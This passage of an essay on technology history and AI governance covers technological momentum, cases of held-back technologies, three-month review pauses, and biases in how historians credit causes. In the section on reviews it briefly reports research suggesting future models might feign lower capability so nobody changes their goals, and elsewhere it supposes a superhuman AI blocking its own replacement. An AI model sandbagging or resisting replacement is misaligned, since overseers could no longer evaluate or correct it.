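The well-off young men who rode the penny-farthing, a bicycle with a huge front wheel, liked its speed and danger, though it now looks like a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle. Other people considered it unsafe, and women could hardly ride it in long skirts. These groups therefore disagreed about which problems the designers had to solve. The lower "safety" bicycle, with a chain driving the back wheel, was better by the standards of people who wanted a safe way to travel.

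Air-filled tyres had a similar history. They made riding more comfortable, but some cyclists thought they were ugly and troublesome. Then bicycles with air tyres began to win races, and the sceptics accepted them as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure", and in this case it happened because people began to use the tyre to solve a different problem.

They also wanted historians to explain successes and failures in the same way. Social causes help explain why the safety bicycle won, just as fashion or prejudice might explain why other designs lost, because people had to decide what "better" meant before any design could be the best one.

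Some developers and customers might want an AI system that does as much research as possible without help, while others want one whose work people can easily check. Buyers or regulators could redirect the research without stopping it by insisting on being able to check the work. Researchers would then have to solve different problems, and they might build AI that is less suited to improving itself.

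Critics of this approach point out that knowing who wanted a windmill doesn't explain how anyone built one that worked. In 1993 the political theorist Langdon Winner added that the approach ignores how technologies affect people once in use, and the groups that had no say in the design.

The bicycle is also a small example. Dafoe began his PhD at Cornell University, in one of the leading departments for this kind of research, and says he was told that technological determinism was a straw man. But he wanted to explain trends that last for centuries, such as the rising speed of transport, which studies of particular inventions did not explain. If air tyres had lost their races, cyclists might have ridden a different bicycle for years, but people would almost certainly still have found faster ways to travel.

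Both accounts can be right, because they describe different scales. Studies of individual designs show choices that could have gone another way, while competition matters more in the long run. For AI, though, a design choice might have much longer-lasting effects, because a badly designed superhuman AI might prevent anyone from replacing it.

### When there is still time to choose

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that societies have more control over a technology while it is new, when people can decide fairly freely what it is for and how far it spreads. Later, the factories, trained workers, suppliers and laws built around it make its course difficult to change. Hughes called this "technological momentum".

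In a 1969 study of the German chemical industry, he described how engineers learned to use hydrogen under very high pressure to make ammonia, an ingredient of fertilizers and explosives. To keep its experts and equipment in use after the First World War, the industry used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to sell in an open market. The chemical company IG Farben's earlier success had left it looking for a customer, and in 1933 it made an agreement with Hitler's government, which wanted fuel for a war and guaranteed the company a price.

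AI companies are gaining the same kind of momentum. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, says that some future progress is already locked in because companies are spending so much on data centres for training new systems. Companies that have paid for data centres will want to use them, and each new one makes it more expensive to ban a certain kind of training.

If Hughes is right, a society that wants to shape AI should act early. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that this is hard because people don't know what harm a technology will do while it is still easy to change. By the time they know, changing it is difficult and expensive. In 2010, for instance, a government could have restricted large neural networks at very little cost, but it would have had no obvious reason to.

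Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices matter. Some claim, for example, that electric cars could have replaced petrol cars a century ago if investors had supported them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that more investment might only have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years. Dafoe agreed that the costs and benefits of a technology usually matter more than who backed it first. On that view, early action would gain less than Hughes suggests, but late action could still help, since a large change in costs could redirect an established industry.

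### Technologies that people held back

People have held back several technologies for decades after they became possible. The reasons differ, as do the potential gains from going ahead.

| Technology | What held it back | What others could gain by going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| New technology in Japan before 1853 | Government policy | Enough military power to force Japan open |
| Supersonic airliners | Noise, fuel costs and a loss of public funding | Shorter flights for a few passengers |
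| Nuclear power in the United States | Public fear and high building costs | Electricity that other fuels could also supply |
| Human cloning | Laws, medical danger and moral objections | Very little |

In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the country banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but it used so much fuel that few people could afford the fare. Countries without supersonic airliners lost almost nothing. Air forces, however, kept flying supersonic planes, since a slow fighter could lose a war. Supersonic flight spread mainly where rivals needed it, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts.

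The American ban was not permanent, either. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it, as companies were again trying to develop supersonic airliners.

Nuclear power is a useful example because the industry had plenty of momentum. American power companies had already built dozens of reactors when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. After the accident, they ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already nearly stopped new orders, so the accident was only one of the causes. Still, a large and well-funded industry with government support almost stopped growing, which one would not expect from Hughes's theory.

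Human cloning looks like the clearest example of successful restraint. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of human babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning may be close to feasible, but nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned child. Most scientists also think cloning a human would be unsafe, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

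But a cloned child would grow no faster than any other and would give its country no special advantage. Bowden's objection to building a machine as intelligent as a man applies much better to cloning people, since there is already an easier way to make them. Breeders and pet owners do pay for clones of valuable animals, and laws in most places allow it.

AI resembles supersonic fighters more than cloned children. A company with better AI can take its rivals' customers, and a government with better AI may be able to attack other countries' computers or design better weapons. The cases show that societies can refuse a technology even when it has strong backers, but they give little reason to think societies would refuse one if doing so made them much weaker than their rivals.

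AI may still be easier to control than this suggests. Developers currently need huge numbers of advanced chips, which a few companies make, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Governments could monitor chips and data centres much more easily than they could monitor people writing programs. If researchers found a way to build superhuman AI with a small training run, governments would lose that advantage, so the chance of stopping the research depends partly on what it discovers.

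### What a three-month review would do

Governments could restrict AI without banning it. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI systems that improve their successors, including careful monitoring, bans on certain methods, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses when a system reaches a certain level. One reason he gives for such limits is that a very large jump between one system and the next would leave society no chance to learn from harm done by an intermediate system. Another is that a single AI with bad goals might corrupt every system after it.

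A pause between generations can have a large effect. In Solomonoff's series, which starts at two years and halves each time, ten generations take about four years.

If reviewers spent three months examining each new system before anyone could use it to build the next, ten reviews would add two and a half years, so ten generations would take about 6.5 years. Solomonoff's four-year limit would also disappear, because there could never be more than four generations in a year.

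A milder rule would let developers carry on while the reviewers work, and would only require each generation to last at least three months.

| Generations completed | No review (years) | Work continues during the review (years) | Work waits for the review (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 5.13 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 5.25 | 6.50 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.75 | 9.00 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 12.75 | 14.00 |

A fixed delay matters more as the systems speed up. If work has to wait for it, a three-month review lengthens the first generation by only an eighth. By the tenth generation, building the system takes about a day and a half, and the review still takes three months. The people who run the reviews would by then have much more influence on the pace than the AI systems that do the research.

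They would also face the most pressure to give way. Clark says that one of the largest tasks at Anthropic is working out how people can "productively get out of the way" of AI, because people often slow it down. By the tenth generation, dropping the review could make a company more than sixty times faster. Even an honest regulator might agree to shorten it, particularly if AI could do some of the checking.

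A review can also miss the problems it is looking for. Google DeepMind tests a system internally, gives it to trusted outsiders, releases it to a limited group and then watches how people use it. The company keeps the model's files to itself so that it can add safeguards later. But *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* explains that testers can miss a dangerous ability if they don't find the right way to bring it out. Research by Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research suggests that future models might pretend to be less capable so that nobody changes their goals. Three months would give reviewers time to look for such problems, but may not be enough to find them.

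Regulators would also need to know how long each generation takes. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report this, especially for a model's initial training and for the later training in which it learns from whether its answers are correct. These times would give some warning of an acceleration, and they are easier to measure than intelligence.

### What happens if someone refuses

The example assumes that every developer accepts the review. If one equally capable developer refuses, the review does not delay the explosion, because that developer completes ten generations in about four years, while the others are still on their third.

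The reviews still gain some time if the developer that refuses them starts behind. If it starts a year late, it finishes ten generations after about five years, so the reviews gain the world one year instead of two and a half. If it starts three years late, it finishes after about seven years, when the careful developers are already done. In this example, the delay equals the careful developers' lead over the one that refuses, up to two and a half years.

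The same arithmetic applies to a company that pauses alone. If it is three months ahead and stops for one month, it will still be ahead, and the world's most advanced system will arrive about a month later than it would have otherwise. If it stops for a year, a rival will pass it after three months, and the remaining nine months will delay only the company. This assumes that the rival keeps to its old pace, but it could catch up sooner if it gains customers or researchers from the pause.

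A leading company can slow the research a little without anyone else's agreement, but a long delay needs rules that cover its competitors. A national law could cover those within one country. Across borders, governments would have to agree on a limit and be able to check that the others were keeping to it. Dafoe argues that the policies of individual companies won't be enough for much more powerful systems, and that AI needs coordinated international governance.

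In May 2026 Clark wrote that slowing AI down to give people more time would probably be good, if there were an elegant way to do it. But he said there was no coordinated global slowdown, and that commercial and geopolitical rivalries were overshadowing the larger question of what AI might do to the human species. Clark co-founded one of the competing companies, but his statement is still evidence against the idea that developers continue simply because they see no reason to stop.

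Some people hope that AI will solve this problem, an idea Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Very capable systems might be so good at cooperating that they could work out agreements which human governments can't, making competition much less intense. He has doubts about it. People can often guess what other people want because they have similar bodies and histories, but two AI systems might have very different goals and hide them from each other. Letting each one inspect the other might not help, since a small hidden change could make a system reverse its behaviour in certain conditions. Systems that did cooperate well might also do so at the expense of everyone outside their agreement. Governments would also need an agreement before developers built such systems, so this help would probably come too late for the first slowdown.

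## How later accounts assign credit

The research-first view predicts that historians, if there are any after a singularity, will credit the engineers. They may well do so, but their verdict would be poor evidence about the cause if they would credit the engineers even when money or a government's decision had made the difference.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineering was decisive. If historians would credit the engineers 90% of the time when they deserved it and 30% when they did not, learning that historians had credited them should raise that probability to 75%. If historians would credit the engineers 80% of the time even when they did not deserve it, the probability should rise only to about 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but there are several reasons to think that undeserved credit is common.

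### Knowing how it turned out

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome of an event affects people's judgment of it. In the first experiment of his paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

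| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students who read no outcome | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

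The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A historian who knows that neural networks succeeded may similarly think that Hinton's long loyalty to them explains a great deal, though the same loyalty would probably look like stubbornness if they had failed.

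Asking people to ignore what they know does not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they had not read the outcome, and the average effect of knowing it was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who had read an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points how likely it would seem to students who had not. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they believed an event had happened, they later remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The founders of AI companies could easily make the same mistake in interviews, so an old email is better evidence of what they predicted than their memory is.

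Attempts to repeat the original work on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online list of replications, records one success from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Psychologists have found the bias in many other kinds of study, so it probably exists, but its size may depend a lot on the material.

Fischhoff accepts that some of the change in people's estimates could be reasonable. A person who doubted neural networks in 2010 should think more highly of them now, but would be wrong to conclude that their success was obvious in 2010.

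Hindsight bias makes whatever happened look more inevitable, including the funding, so it does not favour engineers in particular. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who thought historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". If investors pay for a superhuman AI, later readers may assume that somebody was always going to pay for it and treat the investment as a background condition. They could be right, but they would tend to believe this even if it were false.

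### When the unusual cause gets the credit

People often name an abnormal event as the cause, such as the cigarette that starts a forest fire. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) showed that when an outcome has two causes, this tendency depends on whether the outcome needed both or only one.

In one of their four stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. In some versions Billy is supposed to be there, and in others he is breaking a rule. The detector also differs: in some versions it takes two people to set it off, and in others one is enough. The researchers analysed answers from 426 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. These are the averages for all four stories:

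| Billy's behaviour | The outcome needed both people | Either person was enough |
|---|---|---|
| He broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| He kept to the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Breaking a rule made Billy seem more of a cause when the outcome needed both people, but less of one when either one was enough. A second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules and showed the same pattern with smaller differences, although almost a quarter of the participants were excluded for failing the check questions.

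Icard and his colleagues explain this with a formula. Let P(C) be how readily people imagine a cause C happening, which is higher for normal events, and let P(A) be the same for the other cause. People sometimes imagine that C did not happen and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. At other times they imagine that C did happen and ask whether that would have been enough. If the outcome needs both causes, the strength of C is:

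1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

Suppose a singularity needs both a breakthrough and a lot of money. If people find the money easy to imagine (0.9) and the breakthrough hard to imagine (0.1), the breakthrough gets a strength of 0.99 and the money gets 0.19. If breakthroughs seem routine and large budgets seem extraordinary, the scores swap. The formula predicts that people will credit the engineering as long as they regard huge AI budgets as normal.

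When either of two causes would have been enough, the causal strength of a cause C is its probability, P(C). If an established company and an eccentric start-up both built a superhuman AI, and either machine alone would have caused the singularity, people should see the established company as more of a cause. How much credit an unusual group gets may therefore depend on whether people think the singularity would have happened without it.

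Whether people like the outcome may also affect how they assign credit. When the outcome needed both people, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in the one story that ended well than in the others. People might blame a reckless laboratory for a disaster more readily than they would credit it for a success. But the participants spent a minute or two on a very short story, and historians who spend years in archives may be less easily influenced.

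### Famous names

A writer who credits research still has to say whose research it was. In 1968 Merton, the sociologist who had studied multiple discoveries, described how well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have will receive more. In his follow-up article, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton explains that much of his evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates were unusually believable witnesses because they were describing an injustice that had benefited them.

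One of his examples is a pair of papers that Lewontin, whose argument about bricklayers came up earlier, wrote with the biochemist John Hubby. Both appeared in the same issue of a journal. Hubby's name came first on the paper about their method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper about the results. Other scientists cited the method paper about 310 times and the results paper about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was already well known to geneticists. The results may also have interested more people than the method did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Lewontin's fame.

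Merton's own work is an example, since he admitted using so much of Zuckerman's material in 1968 that she should have been his co-author. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, coined the term "Matilda effect" for the tendency to ignore women scientists or deny them credit.

Prizes strengthen these effects because they go to only a few people. A Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine can be shared by at most three. Hinton shared the physics prize in 2024, but the paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, who could not all share a science Nobel for it, and neither could an engineering team of a thousand people.

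Merton's effect concerns how people divide credit among scientists, so it doesn't show that scientists in general get too much. But the need for a name to credit probably does favour scientists over impersonal causes, such as a fall in the price of coal.

### How James Watt became the inventor of the industrial revolution

In June 1824, five years after the engineer James Watt died, the British prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a public meeting to raise money for a monument to Watt. According to La Vie des idées (2008), people then regarded him as the inventor of the steam engine. The campaign paid for a marble statue in Westminster Abbey.

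The steam engine existed before Watt. Thomas Newcomen had built a working one by 1712, but it wasted a lot of coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

James Watt's fame owed a lot to his son, James Watt junior, who commissioned sculptures, medals, paintings and biographies. Archer-Parre, in *James Watt (1736-1819)*, notes that popular history has played down the people who helped shape Watt's ideas. *Life and Legend of James Watt*, a review of a 2019 biography by David Philip Miller, mentions several little-known engineers who did much of the detailed work in Watt's businesses and sometimes helped with experiments.

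Watt was also politically useful. In *Heroes of Invention* (2007), MacLeod argues that liberals, poor scientists and radical craftsmen all used inventors as figureheads. Praising Watt was a way to say that aristocrats and generals were not the only people who had made Britain great. The groups had different reasons for crediting an inventor, so their agreement was not strong evidence that he deserved it.

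Modern historians mostly ask why the industrial revolution happened in Britain in the eighteenth century. Most of their answers give Watt a much smaller role.

Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain's high wages and cheap coal gave many people a reason to develop labour-saving machines, and that Watt was one of those who succeeded. Suppose a machine costs £100 and saves 500 days of work a year. If a day's work costs two shillings (a tenth of a pound), the machine pays for itself in two years. At sixpence, a quarter as much, it takes eight years, and a sensible employer might not buy it. The historian Jane Humphries and others have objected that many workers, particularly the women who spun thread by hand, earned much less than Allen assumed.

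The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that knowledge and culture were more important than high wages. High wages may make people want a better engine, but they still have to know how to improve one. Scientific American illustrates his idea of "useful knowledge" with steam engines, which people in the Industrial Revolution could improve systematically rather than by trial and error. Mokyr does not credit research alone. The Nobel committee's background paper, which INOMICS quotes, also stresses his finding that society has to welcome technological change.

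In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), Deirdre McCloskey argues that coal, trade and savings had existed in many places without making ordinary people rich, and that their effects were too small to explain how much incomes eventually grew. In her view, incomes grew because people in north-western Europe began to respect merchants and inventors. That respect could explain why so many people tried to invent things, but it is much harder to measure than wages, and it might have followed economic success as well as caused it.

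The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that without Watt's improvement to the steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. If the economy was growing by 1% a year, that is about five weeks of growth. Although the estimate excludes the much wider use of steam after 1800 and assumes that people would have kept using Newcomen's engines, it is very small for someone whom admirers called the inventor of the industrial revolution.

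Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of how new products and firms keep growth going by replacing old ones. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) praises all three but says the committee overstated their work, because growth driven by innovation "is not yet fully explained". Shalizi suggested, half-seriously, that the industrial revolution was itself a singularity. If so, after about two centuries people still disagree about what caused it.

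These explanations are probably better than the speeches of 1824, because their authors compared Britain with other countries instead of looking only at one Briton. But later accounts can also mislead. Records of wages and prices survive better than workshop conversations, so historians may find it easier to measure an economy than to work out what its engineers learned from each other.

### The official story of the atomic bomb

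The first history of the atomic bomb appeared on 12 August 1945, three days after the United States bombed Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department, wrote it for the government, and people soon called it the Smyth Report. Princeton University Press then published it as a book. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, says that the first edition's 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication.

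The Smyth Report mostly covered physics, but the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was also a huge industrial enterprise. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its factories and workforce were comparable in size to the American car industry, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Even at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the physics divisions had only about 20% of the staff in August 1944, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance.

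Schwartz (2008), in *The making of the history of the atomic bomb*, traced this emphasis to secrecy and to Smyth's own interests. *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017), a blog post about Schwartz's work, explains that security rules allowed Smyth to include only information that was already known, was fairly obvious or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Much of the basic physics met this test, but the chemistry and engineering often did not.

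For example, one way to make bomb fuel was to push a uranium gas through barriers that separated the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Smyth could explain the principle and include simple calculations, but he could not reveal how to make the barriers or that engineers had coated the equipment with nickel to keep the gas from corroding it. Some chemical methods for extracting plutonium stayed secret until the 1960s. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, disliked the draft chapters on his laboratory because so much of its real work had been left out under the security rules.

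Wellerstein thinks other readers of Schwartz have underestimated how much the physicists' own interests mattered. Physicists had championed the project and held many of its senior positions, and one of them edited the report. They also sincerely believed their work was central to the project. Wellerstein rejects the historian Jimena Canales's 2017 argument that officials played down chemistry to stop people from comparing the bomb with poison gas. He found no document connecting this worry to the writing of the report, and officials became seriously concerned about such comparisons only after Hiroshima, when Smyth had already finished.

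Schwartz argues that the emphasis on physics in the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945) spread to later histories. Most people can name Oppenheimer, but few have heard of George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led work on the explosives that set off the Nagasaki bomb. Graham calls the report a misinformation campaign, but the physicist Frank von Hippel replied that its information was accurate and that its purpose was to show people what they could discuss. His objection to the word "misinformation" seems fair. Smyth warned in the preface that secrecy had affected the report's "general emphasis", but many readers seem to have forgotten this.

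There is also a reasonable case for crediting the physicists. As Wellerstein says, building a B-29 bomber takes many kinds of expertise too, and nuclear fission is what makes an atomic bomb different from other weapons. Physics is a good explanation for why nobody had an atomic bomb in 1935, but money, factories and government decisions explain much more about why the United States had one before Germany, where chemists had discovered fission in 1938.

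If the best AI algorithms stay secret for decades, early historians may give money and chips too much credit and research too little. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not publish the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety among its reasons. But outsiders can photograph data centres from the air and read about the companies' revenue in the news. Secrecy is therefore one reason to doubt the prediction that early historians will credit the engineers.

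### Three accounts of the AI boom

Writers have already begun to explain the rise of AI, and they emphasize different causes.

Cade Metz, a technology reporter, put researchers at the centre of *Genius Makers* (2021). The book opens with the auction in which Google hired Hinton and his two students, and it follows the people who kept working on neural networks until large companies wanted them. Companies and their money matter a lot in this story, but mainly because the companies compete for a few brilliant people. Metz finished the book before ChatGPT existed. In a 2023 article with several colleagues, he paid more attention to the fears and rivalries of the laboratories' founders, because ChatGPT had made different parts of the pre-2021 history seem important.

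Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. Hao writes about Altman's ambition and OpenAI's decision to build ever larger models. She also writes about workers in Kenya who sorted disturbing text so that AI systems could learn to avoid it, and people in Chile who opposed a data centre because of the water it would use. In her account, powerful people chose this kind of AI, and researchers could have developed other kinds.

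AI companies also publish accounts of their own progress. In 2026 Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude had written and how much of its research Claude had done with only high-level human supervision. Such figures attribute much of the progress to AI. They may be accurate, but Anthropic sells Claude and has an obvious reason to publish them, and a count of approved code doesn't include the contribution of the investors who paid for the chips.

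These accounts explain different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Metz explains how neural networks moved from universities into large companies. Hao explains why a few companies came to control AI and who was harmed, while Anthropic describes how its own work is changing. A reader asking what caused the AI boom could accept most of the facts in all three and still have to decide which outcome to explain.

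These accounts also depend heavily on the available evidence. Metz could interview famous researchers, Hao travelled to meet people whom other reporters had mostly ignored, and Anthropic could count lines of code. It would be much harder to write a book about the chip engineers who made computing a little cheaper every year, because thousands of them contributed and very few did anything dramatic. Early histories therefore tend to credit causes that are easy to see, well documented and attached to a name, which can favour billionaires as well as research.

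### How far back historians look

Two American studies from the 1960s show how much the choice of period can affect the credit given to science. In Project Hindsight, the Defense Department traced the origins of 20 weapons systems. Its researchers identified about 700 important contributions, most of them made since 1945, and classed 9% as science and the rest as technology. Less than 1% came from basic research with no practical aim.

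The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES. It traced five inventions, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about fifty years or more. This time, about 70% of the key events were research done without the eventual use in mind. The studies covered different inventions, and each agency got an answer that suited it, so neither figure is very reliable. But basic research often takes decades to become useful, and a study that covers only twenty years will miss much of it.

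Credit for AI could also depend on where a historian starts. One who starts in 2019 will find a lot of spending on chips and data centres, while one who starts in 1970 will find Linnainmaa's calculation and decades of university research. Looking further back moved credit from researchers to society in Watt's case, but it doesn't always do so.

Later historians can also correct people who overrated their own part in events. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately what share of various household tasks they each did. For most couples, the shares that the husband and wife claimed for themselves added up to more than 100%. People remember their own efforts more easily than someone else's, and a historian who can compare both accounts has a better chance of noticing the error.

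In AI, for example, a later account of the Singularity Institute is much more accurate than an early one, because nobody in 2005 could have known that the introductions it made would matter more than its attempts to design a friendly AI.

Researchers at the centre of the field made a related mistake when they valued powerful ideas above computing power, as Sutskever did in 2016. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI, researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In chess, Go and speech recognition, simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. The researchers had overrated their own cleverness and underrated the falling price of computing, which owed a great deal to the chip industry. Sutton may have overrated his own circle too, since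 he made his name in reinforcement learning, one of the general methods that come out well in his history.
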